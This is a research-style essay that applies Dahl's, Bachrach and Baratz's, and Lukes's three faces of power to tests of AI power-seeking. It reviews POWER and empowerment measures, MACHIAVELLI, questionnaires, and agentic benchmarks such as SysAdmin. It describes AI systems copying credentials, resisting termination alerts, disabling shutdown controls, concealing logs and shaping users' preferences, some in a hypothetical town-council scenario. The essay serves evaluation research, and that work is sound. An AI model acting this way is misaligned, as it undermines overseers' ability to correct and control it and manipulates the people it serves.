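# Which Faces of Power Evaluations of AI Power-Seeking Should Try to Detect

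## Power, its three faces, and evaluations of AI systems

In the study of politics, power usually means the ability of one person or group to affect what others do. Political scientists distinguish three ways of having it, called the faces of power. A party can win when a matter is openly decided, control which matters come up for decision, or shape what other people want so that they comply without conflict. The distinction grew out of a long argument about who ran American towns.

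Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with serious harm from AI systems, also study power. They worry that a system might gain more power than its work requires, and they have built tests to detect this. Most of the tests check whether a system gathers resources, access and options, which is not quite what the political scientists meant by power.

A town council might use an AI system, here called the assistant, to draft its agenda, advise its members and answer letters from residents. Some residents might want a rule requiring a clerk to check the assistant's replies before they go out. This rule would reduce the assistant's freedom.

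### Evaluations, capability and propensity

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. According to *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), evaluators need to name the exact property under test, use a repeatable method, and explain how they get from the results to the conclusion. Many evaluators give the system questions or a simulated job and record what it does. Others also examine the model's internal workings.

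The difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do matters a good deal here. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes the first as the system's capabilities and the second as its propensities. To measure whether the assistant could write a briefing that changes a member's vote, a tester asks for the most persuasive briefing it can produce. To measure its propensity to slant a briefing when nobody has asked it to, the tester asks for an ordinary briefing, leaves room for a slanted one, and checks whether the result is slanted.

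Test results can easily mix capability with propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks because it has a low tendency to manipulate. A tester therefore can't tell from a low persuasion score alone whether the system lacked the skill or the inclination. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities (such as the ability to evade human oversight) and propensities (such as lawlessness) as separate sources of risk.

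Romero and colleagues supply scoring guides for 28 propensities, two of which concern power directly. The first, "need for power", is the tendency to seek personal impact or control. A system scores high on the second, the value "power", if it values status, and control over people or resources, for their own sake. This second guide therefore uses a single scale for control over people and control over resources, although in the council's case one can exist entirely without the other.

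### What "power-seeking" means in AI safety

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, defines power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help achieve goals, whatever the goals are. It classifies people's use of AI to gain power for themselves separately, as misuse. One of its examples of power-seeking is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The AI players earned points only for hiding or finding each other, yet the hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them into barriers because controlling objects helped them hide.

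The theory behind this, called instrumental convergence, holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so staying on helps with that goal and nearly every other. Resources, information and open options are useful in the same way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many if not all of these count as forms of power, and quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

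Tarsney discusses two skeptics, Gallow and Thorstad, who find the existing support for the argument inadequate. After formalizing the claim, he concludes that it contains some truth but may not predict much. Without knowing something about an agent's final goals, one often can't tell which of its options would give it more power. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A town council's assistant has no such chance, so theory alone does little to predict how it would behave, which is a reason to test it.

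Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power beyond what an assigned task requires. For testing purposes, Azarm and colleagues define it more specifically as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned tasks need. The comparison with what the task needs matters because a system that administers computers, for example, needs some permissions to do its job. They therefore set a minimum for each task and look for anything above it.

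Suppose the assistant, while filing the minutes, copies an administrator's password for the council's records server and keeps it, though it doesn't need the password to file minutes. This is a clear case of power-seeking on the definition that Azarm and colleagues use, even though it has not affected anyone so far. No member has voted differently, and no resident has gone unheard.

### The argument over who runs American towns

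The political scientists instead started with the people whose conduct someone had or hadn't changed. Lukes recounts how the argument began in *Power* (2005), an enlarged edition of his 1974 book. Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953) described a city of half a million people in which a small circle of leaders settled policy and most residents had no voice. C. Wright Mills made a similar case about the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956). Robert Dahl replied in 1958 that neither man had seriously tried to check the claim against a range of specific decisions. Dahl did this himself for the city of New Haven and reported in *Who Governs?* (1961) that different people prevailed on different issues, a finding known as pluralism.

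Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered him a year later, and in 1974 Steven Lukes argued that they hadn't gone far enough. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* treats these three works as the core of the "community power debate", which many would date to between the 1950s and the 1980s. The debate was about who governs these towns and how a researcher could find out.

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) opens with a pattern in studies of towns. Sociologists consistently found that a few people held the power, while political scientists just as regularly found it widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz argue that this was no coincidence, because both camps used approaches and assumptions that fixed their conclusions in advance. Stone (2006), looking back on the article, describes it as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist.

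Baldwin thinks the debate was mostly about methods and what to accept as a sign of power in practice, and had little to do with the abstract concept. If he is right, the debate is more useful to designers of AI tests than its subject suggests, because they also have to decide what to accept as a sign of power. A tester who records only one kind of event will miss power that shows up in other ways.

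### The three faces

The first face of power is prevailing in decisions. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl described power as the ability to get someone to do what that person would not have done anyway. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so without him, so he has no power over them. A policeman who turns traffic left or right when most of it would have gone straight ahead does have power. Dahl expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities. In *Who Governs?* he applied the idea by counting whose proposals succeeded and whose failed.

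In the council, for example, a member might propose that a clerk check the assistant's replies. Most members intend to vote yes, but the assistant argues against the motion and adds that the budget papers will be late if it passes. Several members give way and the motion fails. Everyone present can see the conflict and who won it.

Dahl's view of power was broader than the first face. Baldwin points out that Dahl's 1957 concept is broad enough to cover the other two faces, and that Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. The "one-dimensional" label fits the counting of successful proposals and vetoes much better than it fits Dahl's overall view.

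The second face is agenda control, which means deciding which issues and options reach the people who decide, and in what order or form. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a person or group also has power by creating or reinforcing barriers that keep a conflict from being aired in public. These barriers may be rules of procedure, or widely held values that make a complaint seem out of place. On their account, the powerful party takes part in decisions under both faces, openly under the first and, under the second, by working to sustain the rules and values that keep certain issues out. They later called the suppression of a demand before it can be decided on a "nondecision", and critics asked how anyone could study something that didn't happen.

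Suppose twenty residents write to the council to ask for a clerk's check. The assistant sorts the letters under general comments and drafts the next agenda without the item. The members would have approved the check, but they never vote on it. Someone who studied only the council's votes would find no sign of a dispute, but the residents still have their grievance and their letters are still in the file.

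The third face, added by Lukes, is preference shaping, which means changing what people want or value so that they comply without conflict. He suggested that the supreme exercise of power may be to get others to have "the desires you want them to have". People may then accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, or because they have come to value it. Lukes argued that such power works against people's real interests, meaning roughly what they would want if they were free of it. The notion of real interests has been disputed ever since.

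In the council's version, the assistant spends a year answering residents' questions, and whenever human checks come up, it describes them as slow, expensive and rather insulting to the staff. Residents who would have wanted a clerk's check come to dislike the idea, so they write no letters about it. If a member did propose the check, the council would reject it unanimously and sincerely, and the residents would be pleased.

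Lukes prefers the term "dimensions" to "faces", and each of his "views" of power includes the ones before it. Someone who takes the three-dimensional view studies votes and agendas, and also looks for preferences shaped by power.

### Having power and using it

The stolen password is a power resource, like money or computing, and not an instance of any of these faces. An agent can use it to exercise power, but having it is not exercising power. Dahl called such resources the base of power and described the base as "inert, passive" until someone exploits it. A president's veto is part of the base, the threat to use it is a means of exercising power, and the power is visible in how Congress responds.

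Drawing on the philosopher Anthony Kenny, Lukes warns against two opposite mistakes. The "vehicle fallacy" equates power with the resources that go into it. The United States' military superiority in Vietnam, for example, did not amount to power there. The "exercise fallacy" equates power with winning, but power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use. Lukes allows that counting resources can give a clue to where power lies, so a test that counts them can provide indirect evidence of power.

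Power *to* achieve things differs from power *over* other people. In a 2025 preface to his book, which Circus Bazaar published, Lukes adds power *with* others, which people have when they act together toward a shared end. Arguments about instrumental convergence mainly concern power *to*. Tarsney's examples, for instance, are things that increase an agent's ability to reach its goals. An AI system that acquired a bank of solar panels in an empty desert would have more power *to* do things without having power *over* anyone. The three faces all concern power *over*. The two kinds overlap, since getting one's way with a council is a means to many ends, and Lukes treats power *over* as a kind of power *to*.

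Power over people need not hurt them. In 1974 Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting others contrary to their interests, but by 2005 he called this definition a mistake because people can also be powerful by advancing others' interests. For example, an AI assistant influences a council that follows its sound advice about flood defenses, and the council benefits.

This makes test results harder to interpret. The assistant has agenda control as soon as it starts drafting agendas, even if every draft is fair, because the council gave it that job. Evaluators can therefore find that it has power without showing that it seeks power. Capability doesn't determine whether it has power either, since the same model, equally skilled at writing briefings, would have no power over the town if it were used only to suggest recipes.

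A tester can leave open whether a machine can have power at all. Dahl restricted the concept to relations among people, and Lukes in 2025 still attributed social and political power to human agents and not to machines or algorithms. On that view, the power in the example belongs to whoever built or installed the assistant, which may be the right answer when assigning blame. But the question raised by Dahl's policeman example applies equally well to software, so a tester can ask whether the members and residents would have acted differently if the assistant had behaved otherwise.

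The assistant's four acts leave different traces. Copying the password puts a line in a server log, and the task shows that the access was unnecessary. The threat over the budget papers has witnesses and a recorded vote. The missing agenda item leaves some misfiled letters, which someone would have to think to look for. After the year of slanted replies, residents may be content and unable to say when they changed their minds. Lukes holds that power is most effective when it is least observable. If he is right, the acts that are easiest to detect may not be the ones that matter most. Which of these acts should tests look for, and which can they find?

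## Resources, options and access: what current tests count

Current tests would catch the assistant copying the password more easily than its other three acts. Many of these tests draw on a formal definition of power, in which an agent has more power when it can reach more of the outcomes it might want. By this definition, the assistant gains power as soon as it has the password, even if no one's vote changes.

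### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the best-known version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They define POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, as the value an agent can expect from a situation, averaged over the goals it might have.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The first leads to one outcome, and the second leads to three, from which the agent can pick one and keep it. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we give each outcome its own random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The first door is then worth 1/2 on average, since there is nothing to choose. If the agent takes the second door, it gets the best of three draws. The chance that all three fall below x is x³, so the best of them averages 3/4. For n outcomes the average is n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two outcomes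 and about 0.91 for ten, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

The full definition covers agents that go on collecting rewards over time:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward that the best plan would collect from state s onward, and E averages over the possible goals. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards get. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent can reach each of three outcomes in one step and stay there, the formula gives 3/4 again.

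Turner and colleagues give the example of a small world in which the agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down. Shutdown leads nowhere else, so its POWER is 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in either of two states, which gives 2/3. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can't stay in one of them, so its POWER is between 1/2 and 2/3. They then prove more generally that if the options in one state include a relabeled copy of the options in another, most ways of assigning rewards give the first state at least as much POWER. Since shutting down removes options, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown.

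The definition doesn't require other people, so it captures power *to* and not power *over*. Tarsney, whose own definitions are similar, illustrates this with friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them proposed. Each can therefore bring about any result, so they all have absolute power at the same time. But on a council whose members want different things and won't give way, one member's gain in power is at least partly another's loss.

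### How much depends on the assumed goals

Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on which goals the observer considers likely. If the observer is certain that the agent wants only to be shut down, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues address this in their theorems by counting. They start with any set of assumptions about the rewards, swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, and show that at least as many of the resulting sets of assumptions favor the state with more options as favor the state with fewer.

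In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such a count is of very little use in predicting how a given agent will behave. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would prefer to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more swaps that favor crime, but he is no more likely to commit a crime, because an agent acts on the values it has. Whether it could easily have ended up with different values depends on how it learned them, and the model leaves learning out.

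Thorstad also changes the small world by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland. Designers might therefore be able to prevent shutdown avoidance by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or a sophisticated agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them accordingly. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the second answer, but it undermines the original argument, which also relied on counting states.

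Tarsney shows that which of two options gives an agent more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An "easy to please" agent, for whom three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, can expect 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. A "hard to please" agent, for whom one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0, can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Tarsney proves that because of cases like this, no complete ranking of situations by power will reliably predict what agents with unknown goals choose.

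Thorstad's objection applies to predictions, and a test can use observations instead. But reporting how much power an agent gained, rather than only what it took, requires assuming something about its goals. High POWER also doesn't show that an agent has bad intentions. As Thorstad remarks, it may want to be in a good position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis, includes a short proof that extra options can't make an agent's best plan worse, provided that acquiring them has no drawbacks and leaves the old options intact. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke other people to respond.

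### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Empowerment, an older alternative from information theory, measures how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens afterward, without assuming anything about what the agent wants. It is classically defined as the most information that the agent's actions could carry about what it later observes. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) instead uses the actions the agent actually takes, and estimates how much better an observer could predict a later state after learning what the agent had just done. If an agent is equally likely to take any of four actions and each leads to a different state, knowing the action provides 2 bits of information about that state, but it provides none if all four lead to the same state.

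Song and colleagues estimate empowerment from records of agents at work. In a text-based grid game, an agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, and an agent that could push the boxes had more empowerment than one that could only walk around them. On simulated websites, agents with more empowerment did better at their tasks in three of four domains, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94.

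The exceptions show that a model can score high by getting varied results that don't help with its task. On a copy of the website Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment but did badly at its tasks. In about 40 percent of its runs, it left the copy for real websites, where it reached many new pages. In a simulated retail service, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid commands and got back many different error messages.

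In a case study that comes close to power-seeking, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration pages, so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent entered valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The method therefore picked out the moment of gaining access, even though nobody had specified logins in advance. But the agent needed to log in to do its job, so this wasn't power-seeking. Empowerment alone can't show whether a task requires the access.

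More options aren't always better, either. Song and colleagues note that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. They also acknowledge that empowerment misses indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. In principle the formula could probably capture some of this influence, though recording the right things would be hard. For example, if the later state included each council member's vote, a slanted briefing that changed votes would raise the score.

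### Text games and questionnaires

Most practical tests count particular things, such as money, permissions and continued operation, rather than computing POWER or empowerment. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, had a broader list. It consists of 134 text-based games in which a player repeatedly chooses among actions that people and software have labeled for their ethical features. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which used the benchmark, describes its power score as the sum of four parts: physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being, and social influence, which covers effects on the social status of the player or of others. The benchmark lists manipulation separately, as an ethical violation alongside stealing and killing.

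Mujtaba and colleagues ran several agents on ten of the games and set the score of a player choosing at random to 100. An agent trained only to win points scored about 164 for total power, 151 for money and 167 for social influence, so pursuing points in these games raised social influence at least as much as wealth. An agent using Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, scored about 101, barely above the random player.

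The parts of the score can also change by different amounts, which a single total would not show. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the trained agent away from power as strongly as their method allowed, social influence fell to 58, but physical energy and money fell only to around 90.

MACHIAVELLI counts social status and effects on well-being as well as material resources. Social status, though, is closer to a resource than to any of the three faces of power. A character who becomes a duke is more likely to be obeyed, but the score rises before the duke gives an order. Healing a stranger affects their well-being, but it needn't change what they do.

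Questionnaires come closer to testing for power over people. Perez and colleagues published a widely used set in 2022, with items written by language models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 998 of its items on power, 985 on wealth and 953 on survival. Each item presents a short scenario with lettered choices. A model that always picked the first choice would score 37.7 percent on the power items and 61.9 percent on the survival items. Someone comparing the raw scores might conclude that this model cared much more about survival than about power, though it had no preference for either.

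*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the power items as concerning interest in "influence, authority, and control". Scoring guides for longer answers have a similar emphasis. The one in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) runs from 0 to 10 and gives high scores for accepting control over others or over important decisions, even for altruistic reasons. *SYNC* (2026) has one scale for power, including power to influence people or critical decisions, and another for wealth. On both scales, accepting the offer only under ethical conditions scores 4 out of 5, higher than a neutral answer. A model that agreed to chair a committee under strict oversight would therefore score as fairly power-seeking.

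Researchers also give models questionnaires designed for humans. One that appears in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) has three items on power. Only the first, being rich, is about resources. The other two are about telling others what to do and always being the one who makes the decisions.

All of these questionnaires record what a model says about power, which may differ from what it does. The council's assistant could turn down a hypothetical job as mayor and still leave the residents' letters off the agenda. Researchers can also tell a model which attitude to express, and some do so to produce contrasting answers.

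### Tests of agents with access to computers

Azarm and colleagues tested behavior with their SysAdmin benchmark, in which a model administers a Linux computer inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything outside. Each run has ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The model can see the names of all the tasks from the start and gets its test results as it works.

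Every task has an ordinary solution but also leaves room for something more. While setting up secure remote login, for example, a model could add its own key to the main administrator's account and so keep its access. The benchmark covers five dimensions of power-seeking:

- Self-preservation means resisting shutdown or making arrangements to persist.
- Increased autonomy means gaining privileges that the task doesn't require.
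- Resource acquisition includes hoarding computing and collecting unnecessary data.
- Environment modification means making unauthorized changes to the system.
- Strategic concealment includes tampering with logs and misreporting actions.

Azarm and colleagues varied the instructions in two ways. Some runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests, and some included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each of the seven models completed ten runs of ten tasks under each of four conditions (neither, the threat alone, the warning alone, and both), for a total of 2,800 tasks.

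A language model acting as judge flagged 51 of them, or 1.82 percent. Human reviewers confirmed 40 and rejected 11. After correction for such errors, the rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.54 percent. Gemini's corrected rate may still be too high, because the model often treated the visible list of future tasks as permission to start on them. Azarm and colleagues regard this as closer to hallucination than to strategy.

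The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1.00 percent of tasks under the threat alone, against 2.00 percent with neither feature, though these are only about 7 and 14 tasks. Difficulty seems to matter more. Tasks that took 16 to 20 turns had a rate of 8.7 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for those that took five turns or fewer. Of the five dimensions, environment modification had the highest average score, at 2.38 percent, followed by resource acquisition at 0.87 percent. The other three were below 0.35 percent.

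Azarm and colleagues tested whether the judge could recognize power-seeking by running a positive control, a test in which the behavior should certainly appear. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This shows that the judge can detect overt power-seeking, but not that it would catch subtler cases. The reviewers also checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks the judge passed and assumed the rest were clean. If the judge missed any power-seeking in those unchecked tasks, the corrected rates are too low. The results also come from older models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

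Azarm and colleagues left the study's most striking figures out of its power-seeking score and recorded them separately as resistance to goal modification. During some tasks, they sent the model a security alert, with a verification code, that ordered it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. In form, these refusals are the benchmark's clearest case of the first face of power, because someone gives an order and the model openly refuses and gets its way. It is less clear whether they are power-seeking. Opus took the alerts for attempted fraud because they arrived as ordinary user messages, and a cautious human administrator might have done the same.

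In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) use seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. An agent might move credits from another team's budget without approval, submit a job through an account with higher privileges, disable the controls that would shut down its work, or leave hidden notes for its future sessions. Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those 86 runs.

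Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. An agent that takes the shortcut has broken a rule, but if the shortcut is the only way to finish the task, it is debatable whether the agent has gone beyond what the task requires. These results may therefore be better evidence of whether models obey rules under pressure than of whether they want power.

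Later in 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues combined 29 tests into a single score in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. The score multiplies three factors: misaligned motive, harmful capability, and the ability to evade monitoring. Across 13 models, it correlated at 0.84 with how often the models pursued harmful aims undetected in simulations. Power-seeking is part of the motive factor. Persuasion is grouped with deception and sabotage under evading monitoring, so it counts as a way to get past a monitor rather than a form of power.

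Developers report some of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Azarm and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers scheming, situational awareness, deception and specification gaming (meeting a test's stated criteria while defeating its purpose). All of these could help a system gain power, but none is a measure of power over people.

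### The indicators sorted by face

The table sorts the indicators by what they would show if a system scored high on them.

| Indicator | Source or test | Resource or face |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the agent can reach or affect | Turner and colleagues; Song and colleagues | Resource (options) |
| Physical energy and money | MACHIAVELLI | Resource |
| Social influence, as status | MACHIAVELLI | Resource that can support the first face |
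| Other characters' well-being | MACHIAVELLI | Effect on people, but no face by itself |
| Manipulation | MACHIAVELLI, outside the power score | First or third face |
| Stated desire for wealth or survival | Questionnaires | Resource, as an attitude only |
| Stated desire for authority or control over decisions | Questionnaires | Mainly first face, as an attitude only |
| Resource acquisition and increased autonomy | SysAdmin | Resource |
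| Self-preservation | SysAdmin | Resource (options) |
| Environment modification | SysAdmin | Mostly resource (control of a system) |
| Strategic concealment | SysAdmin | Aid to any face, closest to the second |
| Refusal of a security alert | SysAdmin, outside the power score | First face |
| Credits, restricted funds, privileged accounts and hidden notes | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Resource |
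| Overriding maintenance or shutdown controls | Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Resource (options), and first face if it defeats someone's decision |
| Persuasion | Huang and colleagues, under monitoring evasion | First or third face |

Current tests consider more than resources. MACHIAVELLI includes social influence, and the power questionnaires are mostly about authority and decisions. Tests of what agents do with real tools come much closer to considering only resources, since they mainly count access, funds, and control over whether the agent keeps running.

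None of these tests has an indicator designed for agenda control. Concealment comes closest, because a supervisor who never sees a deleted log can't object to what was in it. But the SysAdmin judge checks for the deletion, not whether it prevented an objection. Preference shaping could appear under manipulation or persuasion, which researchers also study separately, but neither counts toward a power score in these tests.

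### Resources that nobody uses

Tests that count resources can mismeasure power, because the two don't always go together. Dahl found that most citizens of New Haven had some political resources, such as votes, time, money or acquaintances, but used very little of them. Two equally rich people could differ greatly in influence because one spent money and evenings on politics and the other didn't. A researcher who had only added up what people owned would have been wrong about who ran the city.

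A test that found the assistant's unused password would likewise reveal little about its influence over the council. A count of resources can also miss power that an agent does exercise. The assistant needs only the access the council gave it when it threatens to delay the budget papers, drops the clerk's check from the agenda or disparages human checks in its replies to residents. A test that counts only excess access would therefore give all three acts a score of zero.

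## The first face: who prevails in open decisions

An open vote leaves a record, which makes the first face the easiest of the three to measure. But a motion that the assistant opposed might have failed anyway, so counting how often the assistant is on the winning side isn't enough to measure its power.

### Dahl's measure

Dahl's difference between two probabilities can be written as a formula. If A is the party whose power is in question, B is the party that responds, and x is the response, the amount of A's power is

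M = P(B does x if A acts) − P(B does x if A does not act)

where P stands for probability. Dahl imagines wanting a student named Jones to read a certain book over the holidays. Jones has 1 chance in 100 of reading it unprompted. A polite request leaves the chance at 1 in 100, so Dahl has no power over Jones's reading by that means. If he threatens to fail Jones, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and M is 0.98.

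Suppose the council passes 70 percent of the proposals that the assistant recommends and 55 percent of those it doesn't. M is then 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. If the two groups of proposals are otherwise alike, about 15 of every 100 recommended proposals pass because of the recommendation. M is 0 when the recommendation makes no difference and 1 when the council passes every proposal the assistant recommends and no others. M is negative when a recommendation makes a proposal less likely to pass, which might happen if the council deeply distrusted the assistant. Dahl's example of negative power is a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn.

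"Doesn't recommend" could mean silence or opposition. When Dahl applied the measure to the US Senate, he separated the effect of a senator working for a bill from the effect of working against it. Suppose the council passes 55 percent of proposals when the assistant is silent and 35 percent when it argues against them. If its support raises the probability of passage by 0.15 and its opposition lowers it by 0.20, its total effect is 0.35. A tester who compared only support with silence would miss the effect of opposition, which is more than half of the total.

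Dahl also required that A act before B responds. He describes a company whose top officials comply at once whenever the president announces a new policy, but the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president beforehand. A tester therefore needs to know both how each council member voted and when they made up their mind.

Values of M for different kinds of decision don't combine into one total. Dahl could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question of which had more power had no answer. An average could badly mislead the council. If M is 0.02 on 45 routine items and 0.60 on five motions about supervising the assistant, the result is a harmless-looking average of about 0.08.

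### How researchers studied towns

Dahl conceded that researchers would rarely have the data to calculate M and would have to use substitutes. He still thought the definition was useful because it lets them see what is wrong with those substitutes. Students of local politics used three main substitutes.

To find out who held power in Atlanta, Hunter asked people who ought to know. Rice (1982) describes his method in *Who Rules in Local Communities*. Hunter collected lists of leaders from sources such as the chamber of commerce, the League of Women Voters and newspaper editors, then had a panel of judges pick the top names. He also asked leaders which ten people from a list of forty they would choose to decide on a project for the whole community. The answers suggested a pyramid with a few people at the top. According to the sociologist G. William Domhoff, critics named this "the reputational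 method" and ridiculed it, but sociologists went on to use it in dozens of towns.

The positional method identifies leaders by their roles in local organizations. Guseman and Hall (1977), in *Identification of Minority Community Leadership for Involvement in Transportation Project Planning*, explain it for Texas highway planners who needed to know whom to consult. The researcher lists the organizations in an area, counts each resident's memberships and offices, and classifies anyone above average on both as a leader.

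The decisional method, which Dahl used in New Haven, studies power through particular decisions. In Guseman and Hall's version, the researcher picks several important decisions, interviews the people involved, and asks who else took part until no new names come up. The researcher then records which stages each person joined, from starting the project to carrying it out. This measures participation, but someone can take part in every stage and still not prevail. Dahl's count of successful and failed proposals is therefore closer to the first face.

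All three have well-known faults. Dahl complained that the question about forty leaders didn't distinguish between issues. If Hunter had asked separately about taxes, schools and attracting industry, he might have got three different rankings. According to Rice, the political scientists Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman also objected that Hunter never proved Atlanta would have run differently without its elite. In terms of M, he lacked the second probability. William Gamson, who studied 54 New England communities, defended asking about reputation on the more modest ground that a reputation for influence is a lasting resource for persuading people, whatever its connection with actual influence.

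The decisional method depends on which decisions the researcher picks. Nelson Polsby, who supported the method, suggested choosing issues by how many people the outcome affects and how much it changes the distribution of resources. Rice also cites Domhoff's complaint that Dahl had an incomplete picture of the people behind New Haven's urban renewal.

Testers can use all of these methods on an AI adviser. They can ask council members how much the assistant sways them (the reputational method), list its roles and permissions (the positional method), and compare its recommendations with the votes (the decisional method). The positional method resembles the tests that count an agent's access to computers.

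### Did the method determine the finding?

In 1966 the sociologist John Walton reviewed 33 studies covering 55 communities, and his results fit Bachrach and Baratz's complaint that each camp's approach determined its conclusions. Researchers who traced decisions tended to find pluralism, while those who asked about reputations tended to find elites. Rice quotes Walton's explanation that an investigator's discipline tends to determine the method, which tends to determine the picture of power. Atlanta seems to be an example. Hunter had found an elite there, and Kent Jennings later used the decisional method and found pluralism, although the city may also have changed in between.

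The difference in method may not fully explain the disagreement. Sociologists and political scientists may have chosen different towns or meant different things by an elite. When L. Vaughn Blankenship used both methods in two small communities in New York State, he found considerable overlap between the people they identified. Guseman and Hall say that the three methods seldom produce identical lists but normally agree substantially on the top leaders. Rice concludes that the two camps may have been observing much the same thing. However, two small communities are weak evidence for this, because people in a small town probably have a good idea of who does what.

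Part of the disagreement was about labels. Robert Presthus remarked that, to some extent, sociologists found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists found oligopoly and called it pluralism. *Community Power Studies*, an encyclopedia article, adds that the two sides were addressing different questions. Pluralists could show that no small elite controlled New Haven, and their critics could show, without contradicting them, that poorer residents had little voice.

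Walton's pattern is still a good reason to use more than one method on the same AI system. If the members say the assistant doesn't influence them but a well-controlled comparison gives an M of 0.15, they have probably failed to notice its influence. If they call it indispensable but M is zero, it has a reputation it could use later. A team that ran only the survey or only the comparison would miss either mismatch. The evaluators' training may matter too, since security engineers are likely to start with permissions and persuasion researchers with changes of opinion.

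### Advisers that back winners

Dahl and two colleagues ran into a different problem when they ranked 34 US senators by influence. They compared how often the Senate passed measures that a senator supported with how often it passed measures the senator opposed. No systematic record existed of what senators had done before each vote, so the researchers used the votes as a substitute. Dahl used the term "the problem of the chameleon" for the resulting flaw, which was that a senator who always guessed what the majority would do and voted with it would have ranked at the top despite having influenced nobody.

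An AI adviser could easily be a chameleon, especially if its developers trained it to give advice that people like. Suppose the council passes 90 percent of routine proposals and 40 percent of contested ones, whatever the assistant recommends. The assistant prefers to recommend routine proposals, so they make up 60 percent of those it recommends and 30 percent of the rest. The pass rates are then

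- recommended: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70
- not recommended: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.55

These are the figures from the earlier example, and the difference is again 0.15, but this assistant has no influence at all.

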